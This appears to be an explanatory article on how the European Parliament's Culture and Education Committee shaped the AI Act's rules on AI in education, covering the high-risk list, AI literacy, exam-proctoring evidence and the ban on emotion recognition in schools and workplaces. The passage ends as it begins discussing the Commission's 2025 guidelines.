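# The European Parliament's Culture and Education Committee and the AI Act's Rules on AI in Education

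## How a parliamentary committee's opinion enters an EU law

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, which brings together ministers of the member states, adopted it in 2024. The Act classes AI as high-risk when schools and universities use it to decide on admission, assess students, judge what level of education suits a person, or watch for cheating in exams. It also bans most systems that read people's emotions in places of education. The Parliament's Committee on Culture and Education (CULT) gave formal advice on the bill in June 2022. The clause on exam monitoring closely follows CULT's wording, while admission and assessment were already in the bill. The ban on emotion recognition did not come from CULT, which left the list of bans to other committees and would have treated emotion monitoring during tests as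 a high-risk use.

### What CULT could do with an opinion

An EU law like the AI Act starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Parliament and Council each settle a position on it, and their negotiators then work out a common text with the Commission in closed talks called trilogues. Inside Parliament, the committee in charge of the bill does most of the work. For the AI Act, the internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE) committees shared the lead. The chairs of the political groups agreed to this arrangement on 1 December 2021, after what Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) described as a seven-month dispute over jurisdiction.

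CULT, which deals with education, culture and media, had the smaller task of writing an opinion, a set of amendments that one committee recommends to the committees in charge. Its rapporteur, the member who drafts the text, was Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member of the Greens/EFA group. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2022) contains a short justification by Kolaja, followed by 71 amendments. Only the amendments are the committee's recommendation. Kolaja wrote in the justification that AI that generates news articles or ranks audiovisual content should count as high-risk, but none of the amendments lists these uses as high-risk.

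CULT also had a stronger formal status than most committees that write opinions. On 16 December 2021 Parliament announced it as an associated committee under Rule 57 of the rules of procedure then in force. Under a forerunner of that rule (European Parliament, 2013), the lead committee had to accept an associated committee's amendments without a vote if they concerned something within the associated committee's exclusive competence. If the two committees shared the competence, the lead committee could reject an amendment, and the associated committee could then put it directly to the plenary, the full assembly of Parliament. The later rule, part of which appears in TermCoord's *Terminology for Parliamentary Work* (2024), a glossary for Parliament's staff, kept the associated committee's right to determine the plenary amendments within its exclusive competence. However, under a 2011 interpretation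 preserved by Parltrack, a site that archives Parliament's records, a lead committee's decisions stayed valid even if it ignored the associated committee's rights, and the remedy was again to go to the plenary.

The evidence suggests that CULT did not have exclusive competence over any of the education provisions, but it does not settle the matter. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) reported in March 2022 that the legal affairs committee (JURI) had exclusive competence over subjects such as transparency and human oversight, and listed CULT among the committees that only advise. This slightly understates CULT's role, since the minutes of a joint hearing on 21 March 2022 (European Parliament, 2022) put the same asterisk beside CULT as beside legal affairs and industry, and none beside environment or transport. But in their draft report of 20 April (European Parliament, 2022), the lead rapporteurs,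 Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, rewrote one of the education entries in the high-risk list and added another, which would have made little sense if those entries had belonged to CULT alone.

Shared competence is therefore the more likely reading. IMCO and LIBE were probably free to reject CULT's education amendments, so where CULT's wording got through, they chose to keep it.

Associated status also did not guarantee CULT a place in the trilogues. Under the rules of procedure in force at the time (European Parliament, 2023), the lead rapporteurs headed the negotiating team, and the only others assured a seat were the chair and the shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate for the other political groups. Mańko (2024) explains in *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure* that Parliament has since changed its rules, abolishing associated committees from 16 July 2024. Any committee that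 writes an opinion on a bill may now take its rejected amendments to the plenary, and its rapporteur attends, as an adviser, the meetings that prepare the negotiations.

### The levels of regulation, and the Commission's starting point

The AI Act regulates AI mostly by what people use it for. Its strictest rules are the prohibitions in Article 5. The next level covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell and organisations may use only under conditions that include risk management, checks on training data for bias, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III lists high-risk uses by field, and its point 3 covers education. For some other systems, such as chatbots, people must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine. This transparency requirement may also apply to high-risk systems. Most remaining systems have no specific requirements.

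The difference between the top two risk levels, prohibited and high-risk, matters most for judging CULT. High-risk uses are permitted on conditions. Benifei and Tudorache wrote in their draft that high-risk systems are neither prohibited nor undesirable, and that meeting the requirements should make them more trustworthy and more likely to sell. Some members thought the conditions were too light. In *The AI Act from the CULT perspective*, Kolaja objected that the Commission's proposal would let many providers, the companies that develop and supply the systems, check their own compliance without an outside body's approval.

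The Commission made that proposal on 21 April 2021, as the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) confirms. (Kolaja's preface to the opinion mistakenly gives 24 April.) The proposal had two high-risk entries for education. One covered AI that determines access to educational and vocational training institutions or assigns people to them. The other covered AI that assesses students or people taking tests commonly required for admission. The Commission gave its reasons in recital 35, one of the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law and explain it without creating duties. It said that such systems may set the course of a person's education and career, and so affect their ability to earn a living, and that badly designed systems may continue old patterns of discrimination. The proposal had no entry for software that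 monitors exams or for software that steers students towards a course of study.

Emotion recognition systems use AI to infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as the face or voice. The proposal's main rule for them was in Article 52, which required anyone using such a system to inform the people exposed to it. The proposal itself would have allowed a school to use one in a classroom if it told the pupils, provided that the system did not also decide on admission or assess them.

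### What CULT had asked for before the proposal

CULT took a position on AI in schools before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in education, culture and the audiovisual sector* (2021) was an own-initiative report, a non-binding text in which Parliament sets out its wishes without a legislative proposal to amend. Sabine Verheyen, of the centre-right EPP group, was the rapporteur. Kolaja, who later wrote CULT's opinion on the AI Act, was shadow rapporteur for the Greens. CULT's members voted on the report in mid-March 2021, according to the minutes of the European Parliament (2021). The report is dated 19 April, two days before the Commission's proposal, and the plenary adopted the resulting resolution on 19 May.

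According to Parltrack's summary, members called on the Commission to include education in the rules for high-risk AI because data on pupils and students are particularly sensitive. They wanted educators and learners to help decide how schools deploy AI, and teachers to be trained in digital and AI skills. They also asked the Commission to prioritise digital skills, media literacy and AI skills. Members wanted the high-risk rules to cover education as a whole, whereas the Commission later listed two uses.

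CULT was probably not the reason education was on the high-risk list in the Commission's proposal. It voted about five weeks before the Commission published the long and technical bill, when the list was probably close to final. CULT was also not the first committee to make the demand. In April 2020, members of the internal market committee were already amending a draft opinion for CULT's report that called on the Commission to include the education sector among high-risk applications. The draft gave the same reason, the sensitivity of data on "pupils, students and other learners", and the summary of the 2021 resolution uses the same words. CULT probably borrowed from the internal market committee, which was advising it.

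### From proposal to law

The bill took a little over three years to become law.

| Date | Step | For–against–abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission presents its proposal | — |
| 19 May 2021 | Parliament adopts the resolution based on CULT's own-initiative report | 623–12–61 |
| 16 December 2021 | Parliament announces the joint lead of IMCO and LIBE, and CULT's associated status | — |
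| 15 March 2022 | Kolaja presents his draft opinion to CULT | — |
| 20 April 2022 | Benifei and Tudorache issue their draft report | — |
| 15 June 2022 | CULT adopts its opinion | 24–0–0 |
| December 2022 | Council settles its position | — |
| 11 May 2023 | IMCO and LIBE adopt their joint report | 84–7–12 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | 499–28–93 |
| 8–9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal in trilogue | — |
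| 13 February 2024 | IMCO and LIBE approve the deal | 71–8–7 |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament adopts the Act | 523–46–49 |
| 21 May 2024 | Council adopts the Act | — |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU's Official Journal publishes it | — |

CULT's opinion drew support from every political group, from The Left to the far-right ID, in a vote that Agence Europe's *Report on opinion of Marcel Kolaja on artificial intelligence adopted* (2022) covered the next day. The vote came later than planned. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a notice on Kolaja's presentation in March, had announced it for 16 or 17 May. Because of the delay, the lead rapporteurs' draft was eight weeks old when CULT adopted its opinion. Nothing in that draft can derive from the adopted text, though Kolaja's own draft had been in circulation since March. Radel-Cormann's *EU Institutions reached agreement on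 AI Act* (2024) dates the Council's position to December 2022, between CULT's opinion and Parliament's position, so a phrase in the final Act may have come from the governments rather than from CULT.

In May 2026, negotiators agreed to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules for education to 2 December 2027, as IAPP reported in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

### How to test for influence

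Nobody records when a phrase passes from one committee's paper into another's, so the evidence is circumstantial: how close the wording is, which text came first, who else could have supplied the words, and what the people involved said about it. A short provision on AI literacy, the knowledge and skills people need to use AI sensibly, shows how much such evidence can prove.

The Commission's proposal had no article on the subject. CULT proposed a new one, Article 4b, whose second paragraph resembles Article 4 of the Act as adopted in 2024:

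| | CULT's Article 4b(2), June 2022 | Article 4 of the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers and users | Providers and deployers (the Act's later word for organisations that use AI) |
| The duty | Promote tools, and take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", the same level |
| Whose literacy | Staff, and others who operate or use the systems on their behalf | The same people |
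| What to take into account | Technical knowledge, experience, education and training, and the "environment" of use | The same list, with "context" for "environment" |
| People affected | Those on whom the systems are to be used | The same |

Two drafters working independently would be unlikely to list the same considerations in the same order. The definition of AI literacy in Article 3 of the Act has a similar history. CULT had proposed a recital about skills and knowledge that let people make "an informed deployment" of AI and "gain awareness about the opportunities and risks", and both phrases appear in the definition.

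The timing also fits, and Parliament's position of June 2023 links CULT's opinion to Article 4. That position, summarised in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, took over most of the first paragraph of CULT's article, under which the Union and the member states were to promote AI literacy. It kept even the less predictable details, a "proper gender and age balance" and the aim of "democratic control of AI systems". Article 4 omits that paragraph. CULT's text was therefore stronger than Article 4, because it bound public authorities as well as companies and did not qualify the duty with the words "best extent".

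Other possible sources are harder to rule out. Four more committees were writing opinions on the same bill, and members of IMCO and LIBE could table amendments, any of which might have contained similar language. The words may also have come from outside Parliament, since a committee can be the first to vote for a clause that somebody else wrote. Kolaja attached to the opinion a voluntary list of 15 people and organisations that had given him input, including the digital rights network EDRi, the children's privacy group Defenddigitalme, Huawei, and the Czech testing company Scio.

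There is no direct testimony that the AI literacy provision came from CULT. Kolaja did not mention AI literacy in his preface to the opinion or in the article he wrote before presenting his draft. In that article, he did name exam-monitoring software as the first example of high-risk AI in education that came to mind. Such testimony has limits, because a rapporteur can say what he wanted but is a less reliable witness to why other committees agreed, and politicians like to claim credit. CULT remains the most likely source of Article 4's wording, through Parliament's 2023 position, but an earlier amendment in the same words would overturn that attribution.

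## Tracing the high-risk list: admission, assessment, placement and exam monitoring

Point 3 of Annex III, the education part of the high-risk list, grew from two entries in the Commission's proposal to four in the 2024 Act. CULT and Parliament each proposed two new entries, one on exam monitoring and one on placement. The exam monitoring entries are almost identical, but the placement entries differ in substance. The Council rewrote the Commission's two entries and added none. The trilogue negotiators therefore had three official texts to reconcile, which Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) prints side by side. CULT's opinion was not one of them, so it affected the negotiations only through what Parliament had taken from it.

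The table compares CULT's amendments with the three texts and with the Act. Parliament's wording comes from its published amendments (European Parliament, 2024).

| Item in the Act | Commission 2021 | CULT 2022 | Council 2022 | Parliament 2023 | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Admission | "determining access or assigning" people to educational and vocational training institutions | Same, with "training" for "vocational training" | Access, admission or assignment to institutions "or programmes at all levels" | Adds systems that "materially influence decisions on admission" | Access, admission or assignment to institutions "at all levels" |
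| (b) Assessment | "assessing students", and people taking "tests commonly required for admission" | Same, with "training" for "vocational training" | "evaluate learning outcomes", including when the outcomes steer the learning process | As the Commission, with a small change of wording | As the Council, without "or programmes" |
| (c) Placement | No entry | "determining the study programme or areas of study" that students follow | No entry | "assessing the appropriate level of education for an individual" and materially influencing the level that person receives or can access | Assessing "the appropriate level of education" that a person will receive or can access |
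| (d) Exam monitoring | No entry | "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests" at education and training institutions | No entry | Same phrase, "in the context of/within" education and vocational training institutions | Same phrase, "in the context of or within" such institutions "at all levels" |

### Admission and assessment

CULT had no effect on items (a) and (b). Its Amendments 65 to 67 proposed only to replace "vocational training" with "training" in the heading and the Commission's two entries. The change would have extended the list to courses that do not prepare people for a job, though many of these probably count as education anyway. Parliament did not adopt it, and "vocational" remains in the Act.

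Most of the changes that reached the Act came from the Council. The Council and Parliament both explicitly added admission to item (a), but the phrase "at all levels" came from the Council. Parliament also wanted to include systems that materially influence an admission decision, which would clearly have covered software that ranks applicants for a human admissions officer. The Act omits those words and is less explicit about software that only advises.

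The Council wrote almost all of item (b). *EU AI Act scope of education* (2022), by Jisc, the British body that provides digital services to universities and colleges, described the Council's entry on assessment as significantly different from the Commission's. People had usually summarised the Commission's version as high-stakes assessment. The Council's version covers the evaluation of learning outcomes, even when a school uses the results only to decide what a student learns next. It can therefore apply to teaching software that picks a pupil's next exercise based on the answers to the last one.

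### Placement: the subject or the level

CULT's Amendment 68 was about what students study, while item (c) of the Act is about the level at which they study. This difference matters for Kolaja's own example. In a press release after CULT's vote, European Pirates' *AI Act* (2022), he warned of software that would "only recommend boys as suitable students for ICT" (computing).

Suppose a secondary school uses such a program and it steers girls towards languages. The girls' courses are at the same level as the boys' and may lead to the same universities, so the program has not assessed anyone's appropriate level of education. Item (c) fits a different kind of system, such as one that sorts pupils between academic and vocational schools.

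Other entries could cover some software of this kind. Item (b) may apply if the software bases its advice on an evaluation of pupils' work. Item (a) may apply if it assigns pupils to places, although that entry mentions only institutions, while Recital 56 of the Act, which explains the education entries, also mentions programmes. Software that recommends subjects from a questionnaire about pupils' interests could fall outside all of these entries. CULT's wording also had a gap, because it covered AI that determines a student's programme, and the software in Kolaja's example only recommends one.

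The closest known forerunner of item (c) came from Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the Greens/EFA group. Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes an amendment to the lead committees' report, dated 13 June 2022, on AI for "assessing the appropriate level of education for an individual". Like Parliament's later text, the amendment also mentions the level that the person will receive or be able to access. Lagodinsky may have been adapting someone else's wording, because Benifei and Tudorache had already added an education entry in their April draft. But his amendment predates CULT's vote by two days and does not resemble CULT's entry. At most, CULT strengthened the case for giving placement its own entry.

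### Exam monitoring

The evidence for CULT's influence is much stronger for exam monitoring. CULT's Amendment 69 and item (d) share nine consecutive words, "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests". Only the description of the place changed, from CULT's "at education and training institutions" to Parliament's "in the context of/within", which probably makes it clearer that the entry includes exams students take at home. The Act has "or" where Parliament had a slash. The Council's list did not mention exam monitoring, so the entry must have come from Parliament's side of the negotiations.

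Kolaja made the earliest known use of the phrase within Parliament. Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists two of his amendments that use nearly the same words and would have banned such monitoring for minors. Their numbers place them among the amendments that CULT's members tabled on 1 April 2022, before the lead rapporteurs issued their draft on 20 April and before the lead committees' amendments, which are dated June.

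Another member may have proposed the same entry on exam monitoring directly to the lead committees. Lagodinsky's amendments to the education entries there are numbered 3098, 3100 and 3103, and his next one, 3109, concerns employment. The amendments numbered in between came from other members, and one of them may have listed exam monitoring. Lagodinsky's did not, and in CULT he had proposed banning it. If such an amendment exists, CULT's opinion was only one of two ways the entry could have reached Parliament's position, though the phrase would probably still have come from Kolaja or someone who advised him.

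A sentence in the recitals makes the route through CULT more likely. CULT's proposed recital 34a called AI in education "crucial" for modernising education systems, raising quality and making digital education more widely available. Parliament's version of recital 35 opens with almost the same sentence, with "important" in place of "crucial", and then lists exam monitoring among the high-risk uses. The sentence began as an amendment by Dace Melbārde, a Latvian member of the conservative ECR group. Parltrack's *Activities of Dace MELBĀRDE related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 52 amendments by her, all tabled in CULT. Whoever rewrote the recital for Parliament therefore probably had CULT's opinion to hand.

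CULT also added to recital 35 a list of groups that badly designed systems might discriminate against, including women, people with disabilities and people of certain ethnic origins. The same list appears in Parliament's version and in the Act, but this match is not evidence of the same kind, because the Commission had already used the list in its recital on employment and anyone could have copied it from there.

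Melbārde did not want exam monitoring on the high-risk list. Another of her amendments would have treated systems that monitor students during tests as minimal risk by default. CULT members' proposals ranged from a ban to almost no regulation, and both Kolaja and Melbārde voted for the middle position, high-risk status.

### The exemption for plagiarism checks

CULT also tried to keep AI that checks students' work, for instance by searching exam papers for plagiarism, off the high-risk list. In the opinion published by the European Parliament, CULT's version of recital 35 ended with a sentence excluding such tools. Neither Parliament's recital nor the Act's includes that sentence.

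The omission does not by itself make plagiarism checkers high-risk. Item (d) covers behaviour during tests, whereas a plagiarism checker usually examines the finished text. Whether such a check is part of evaluating learning outcomes under item (b) is less clear. CULT's sentence would have helped providers argue that it is not, though a recital could not have settled the question.

In hindsight, Parliament was probably right to leave the sentence out. CULT adopted its opinion five months before the release of ChatGPT, when checking for plagiarism mostly meant comparing a text with existing ones. Many teachers now also use detectors that estimate whether AI wrote an essay, and providers could have claimed the exemption for these too, whether or not they were reliable. The early ones were not. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a 2023 test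 of fourteen detectors with an overall accuracy below 80%. It also describes a study in which detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native writers of English, but classified American eighth graders' essays almost perfectly. In a later test that it reports, false positives were rare.

### Why institutions monitor exams

Exam-monitoring software may confirm a student's identity, restrict what the student's computer can do, and record the student through a webcam. According to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), the AI tools include face detection, gaze tracking and keystroke analysis. The software typically flags behaviour that looks suspicious, and a person then decides whether the student cheated.

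Many universities turned to such software because the pandemic left them few other ways to hold exams. The University of Amsterdam looked into it after closing its buildings, according to a court judgment reproduced by Eskens (2021). On 11 May 2020, its board approved Proctorio, a widely used monitoring program, for the duration of the crisis and only for exams that had no suitable alternative.

Universities also had reason to worry about cheating. Newton and Essex, cited in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, reviewed surveys in which 29.9% of students admitted to cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7% during it. They caution that such surveys probably underreport cheating.

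Exam results provide less clear evidence for the same conclusion. Dendir and Maxwell (2020) studied 648 students in two online courses that introduced webcam monitoring but otherwise changed little. Average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower than in earlier, unmonitored groups. Less cheating may explain some of the drop, but stress from the monitoring or differences between the groups could also have lowered scores. *Examining the Examiners* (2021), a study of students' views on privacy and security, describes earlier research as sometimes contradictory. One study found more cheating in online courses than in person, while another found it about as common in online classes as in traditionally supervised exams.

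### How much cheating the software catches

There is less evidence that the software detects cheating than that it discourages it. In 2021 Bergmans and colleagues tested Proctorio on 30 computer science students at the University of Twente, six of whom they had asked to cheat. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* reports that the software flagged none of the six, while a human reviewer caught one. Six cheaters are too few to estimate a detection rate, and computer science students are probably better than most at evading software, but the result is still poor for a product that universities were relying on.

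In *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered four monitoring programs used in American law schools and bar exams. They found that a user could easily bypass all the anti-cheating measures. This is evidence of what a determined cheater can do, but weaker evidence of how the programs work on everyone else.

*Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023) surveyed 26 educators who used proctoring tools. Eleven agreed that monitoring reduced cheating and eleven disagreed. As a group, they were less confident that the software would catch a cheater. If believing that the software works deters students from cheating, it may be useful to a university even when its flags are poor evidence against any one student.

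These tests are several years old, and current products may do better, but newer evidence is scarce. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, from July 2026, still uses Dendir and Maxwell's 2020 results as its benchmark for the effect of webcam monitoring, and describes that benchmark as deliberately generous.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Exam-monitoring software can be right about most students and still produce mostly wrong flags, because honest students usually far outnumber cheaters. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 exam sittings with cheating in 100, software that flagged 80% of the cheating and 3% of the honest sittings would produce 80 correct flags and 297 wrong ones.

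| | Sittings | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 297 | 9,603 |
| Total | 10,000 | 377 | 9,623 |

Of the 377 flags, 297 (79%) are false, so a teacher who treated a flag as proof would usually be wrong, even though the software judged about 97% of all sittings correctly.

The result depends heavily on how common cheating is. If students cheated in 1,000 of the 10,000 sittings, the same software would produce 800 true flags and 270 false ones, so only about 25% of the flags would be wrong. The surveys of Newton and Essex do not show which case is more realistic, because they measure how many students admit to having cheated, not how many exams involve cheating.

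Careful human review can clear most of the honest students, but an accusation does harm even when it is dismissed. Pitt and colleagues (2021) interviewed students who had faced proceedings for contract cheating (paying someone else to do one's work), and the students described the experience as "mess, stress and trauma". Software that only flags students can therefore still do serious harm, which is a good reason to reject Melbārde's minimal-risk default.

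### Skin tone and the Pocornie case

False flags may also affect some students more than others. Kolaja's press release gave the example of software trained mostly on images of lighter skin, which might report a darker-skinned student for holding a dark object. Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) had already found some evidence for the general concern when they examined the flags that a major monitoring program had given about 357 students in four courses at an American university. The program was significantly more likely to mark Black students and students with darker skin for review, and women with the darkest skin were the most likely to be marked. The study covered one program at one university, and a mark for review is not a finding of cheating. But it compared students in real exams, so it is more informative than a laboratory test of face recognition.

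The best-known European case shows how hard it is to prove such bias in one person's case. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, took exams under Proctorio during the pandemic. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022), the software sometimes failed to find her face and occasionally ejected her from an exam, with messages such as "room too dark". She complained to the university, which denied any discrimination and blamed an unstable internet connection. Proctorio told the university that an external investigation had found nothing wrong with the software. In September 2022 the education minister told the Dutch parliament that VU had relied on a confidential study from the software's maker (Dijkgraaf, 2022).

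Pocornie took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent body whose rulings are not binding. In December 2022 the institute found enough reason to suspect discrimination, so the university had to disprove it. The university then produced an analysis of its login data showing that Pocornie had not had significantly more trouble than other students taking the same exam.

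The institute accepted this in its final ruling on 17 October 2023. It found that the software had not discriminated against Pocornie, NL Times reported the same day in *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023). According to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'*, the institute attributed a slow identity check and a restart to causes such as a poor connection or glasses. But it left open whether Proctorio or similar software might discriminate in other situations.

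Pocornie did win on how the university had handled her complaint. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) reported that the institute attributed the university's seven-month delay to racial discrimination. VU Amsterdam's own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), said more mildly that the university had not handled the complaint carefully enough. The university apologised and promised to reconsider whether it could hold remote exams responsibly.

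The case is better evidence for regulating exam-monitoring software than for bias in Proctorio, for which it is weak evidence. It concerned access to exams, not flags for cheating. Pocornie could describe what had happened to her, but only the university had the login data showing how other students had fared, and only the company knew how well it had tested the program on darker skin. The high-risk requirements on record-keeping and checks for bias oblige providers to produce much of that evidence before a student complains, but do not guarantee that the student will see it.

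## Tracing the ban on emotion recognition in schools and universities

Unlike the entry on exam monitoring, the ban on emotion recognition did not reach the Act through CULT. The EU's data protection bodies called for such a ban in 2021, and Kolaja proposed one in CULT the following year. The lead committees added a ban to Parliament's position in 2023, and the trilogue negotiators then narrowed it.

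### The data protection bodies' call for a ban

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal, EDPB and EDPS (2021) called the use of AI to infer people's emotions "highly undesirable" and asked for a ban, with exceptions only for specified uses in health or research, with safeguards. They wanted the ban to apply in all settings and did not single out schools.

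The two bodies gave little reasoning specific to emotion recognition. More broadly, they complained that the Commission had drafted Article 5 so narrowly that it might be meaningless in practice. They wanted intrusive AI that affects human dignity to be prohibited rather than classed as high-risk, and they also objected to systems of unproven scientific validity, such as the polygraph.

Campaigners used the opinion to press for more. The digital rights network EDRi argued in *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines* that data protection law already gave people a strong basis for resisting such systems but left loopholes. It also complained that the proposal did not even class emotion recognition as high-risk. This was nearly right, since the proposal classed it as high-risk only when used by police, migration and border authorities.

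### Kolaja's two proposed bans

Kolaja's Amendments 103 and 184, which Parltrack reproduces, would have banned emotion recognition outside health and research. His recital used almost the same words as the data protection bodies' joint opinion, including the phrase "infer emotions of a natural person", so he or someone advising him probably took them from there.

The exception covered more than health care and research. Amendment 184 defined it by reference to three grounds in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Those grounds also include social care, public archives, statistics and assessing whether an employee is fit to work.

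Kolaja argued that the technology is based on the false assumption that people everywhere express emotions in the same way. In a press release of 31 March 2022, European Pirates quoted his example of a job applicant whom the software wrongly classifies as lying because the interview is stressful. He accepted that emotion recognition could help research on autism, for instance, but did not want companies to reuse it for targeted advertising.

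Kolaja justified his proposed ban on monitoring minors in exams (Amendments 104 and 185) by citing schools' power over their pupils. Under his ban, universities could still have monitored adult students. Lagodinsky's competing proposal (also on Parltrack) would have protected students of all ages, but its operative text did not mention education. It covered any AI that could be used for "intrusive monitoring and flagging" of fraud or rule-breaking, which might have included fraud detection in banks.

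Kolaja tabled all four amendments in CULT. Their numbers fall within the range labelled as CULT's in Parltrack's *42 Amendments of Peter POLLÁK related to 2021/0106(COD)*, and according to the press release of 31 March, he tabled the emotion recognition ban as CULT's rapporteur.

### Why CULT adopted neither ban

According to the press release that European Pirates issued after the vote on 15 June 2022, most of the shadow rapporteurs considered Article 5 outside the scope of CULT's opinion, so the negotiators left it entirely to the lead committees. European Pirates is Kolaja's own party and had some interest in presenting a defeat as a procedural matter. But its account fits the adopted opinion, whose amendments skip from a new Article 4b to Article 6.

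If the account is right, CULT did not reject either ban on its merits, and its unanimous vote does not show how many members would have supported one. The procedural argument was reasonable for a general ban on emotion recognition, which would have affected shops and police stations as much as schools. It was much weaker for a ban on monitoring minors in exams, because such monitoring is plainly a matter of education.

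Kolaja's justification also differs from the opinion's amendments on Article 5. In the version published by the European Parliament, he still proposes to extend the ban on social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character) to private organisations and to ban remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places. No amendment makes either change. Kolaja probably wrote the justification for his draft and did not update it. The justification does not mention emotion recognition.

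### What CULT adopted instead

CULT's Amendment 16 added a sentence to recital 35 stating that AI that monitors "students' behaviour and emotion during tests" should be high-risk because it interferes with privacy and data protection. Under this amendment, schools could have used emotion recognition in exams if they and the provider met the high-risk requirements. Peter Pollák, a Slovak member of the EPP group, had tabled the same sentence in April, though he may have been reworking Kolaja's draft.

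Even this protection was limited, because it appeared only in a recital. The matching entry that CULT proposed for Annex III covered only software for detecting prohibited behaviour. Software that measured students' stress during a test without looking for cheating would have fallen under the recital but probably not Annex III.

Amendment 52 concerned the duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating. CULT wanted users of such systems to do this "in a timely, clear and intelligible manner" and, where appropriate, to explain how people could appeal against the system's use on them. Parliament's 2023 position used the quoted phrase, but the Act does not. The amendment would have helped students object to emotion recognition without giving them a right to refuse it.

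### How the ban entered Parliament's position

The ban on emotion recognition came in through a compromise amendment, a text that negotiators from the political groups agree on to replace many competing amendments. Benifei and Tudorache had not proposed the ban in their draft report of April 2022. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List on the Draft Report* (2023), dated three days before the lead committees voted, lists the amendments that the compromise on new prohibitions would replace. Only one came from CULT, an amendment to recital 15 that added workers' protection and gender equality to a list of rights.

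Kolaja could also have influenced the ban through the lead committees. The list names him as a co-signatory of twelve amendments to Article 5 that Green members tabled there, but it gives only amendment numbers and names, so it does not show whether any concerned emotion recognition. Social democrats, liberals and members of The Left had also tabled new prohibitions, many of them overlapping, so the ban probably had several sponsors. Kolaja may have been one of them, but as a Green member rather than on behalf of CULT.

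Pingen (2023) reported in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* that Parliament's ban covered law enforcement, border management, the workplace and educational institutions. It had no exception for health or research. Its operative words were again "infer emotions of a natural person". The phrase most likely came from the data protection bodies, whose joint opinion Parliament formally referenced in another amendment. Kolaja had used it too, but the lead committees could have taken it directly from the joint opinion.

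### What the trilogue changed

The Council's position contained no ban on emotion recognition. In the deal of December 2023, Parliament kept the ban for workplaces and education but gave it up for law enforcement and border management, where emotion recognition is classified as high-risk. The negotiators also added an exception for medical or safety reasons.

| Text | Where the ban would apply | Exceptions |
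|---|---|---|
| EDPB and EDPS, June 2021 | Everywhere | Specified health or research uses, with safeguards |
| Kolaja's amendments, April 2022 | Everywhere | Three GDPR grounds, including health care and research |
| CULT's opinion, June 2022 | No ban | — |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Law enforcement, border management, workplace, education | None |
| AI Act, 2024 | Workplace, education | Medical or safety reasons |

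Campaigners objected that the deal did not protect suspects and migrants, who have little power to refuse. The criticism is serious because the Act's own reasons for the ban also apply to them. Recital 44 cites weak scientific foundations and the imbalance of power at work and in education. The software is no more reliable at a border, and the imbalance there is probably greater. Governments may have a stronger interest in detecting crime than schools have in detecting boredom, but that interest can justify using the software only if it works.

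### What Article 5(1)(f) prohibits

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers "the placing on the market, the putting into service for this specific purpose ..." of the systems concerned, so it binds both the company that sells a classroom emotion detector and the school that uses one. If a teacher used a general-purpose AI model to judge pupils' moods from a video, the school could break the ban even though the model's provider had not supplied it "for this specific purpose".

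The ban covers AI systems used "to infer emotions of a natural person". Recital 18 gives examples such as happiness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes merely detecting an obvious expression or gesture, so software may be used to detect that a student is smiling but not to infer that the student is happy.

The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers both emotions and intentions, but Article 5(1)(f) refers only to emotions. Exam software that uses eye movements to infer that a student intends to cheat is therefore probably outside the ban, though it may well be high-risk.

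The ban covers only systems that infer emotions from biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) does not state this limit, which comes from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system and from recital 44. The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the GDPR's definition, it does not require that the data can identify the person, so a camera that analyses faces without recognising anyone can fall under the ban.

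The ban applies only in "the areas of workplace and education institutions". This covers Kolaja's example of the job interview, at least on the Commission's reading, but not his example of targeted advertising. The ban exempts systems intended for "medical or safety reasons". Recital 44 adds the word "strictly" and gives therapeutic use as an example. The ban has no exception for research, but the Act does not apply to AI developed and used solely for scientific research. A university laboratory could therefore study an emotion detector built solely for research, but the university could not install a commercial one in its lecture halls.

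### The Commission's examples from education

The Commission published guidelines on the prohibited practices on 4 February 2025. They do not bind the courts, but they show how the Commission interprets the law. Several of their examples come from education.

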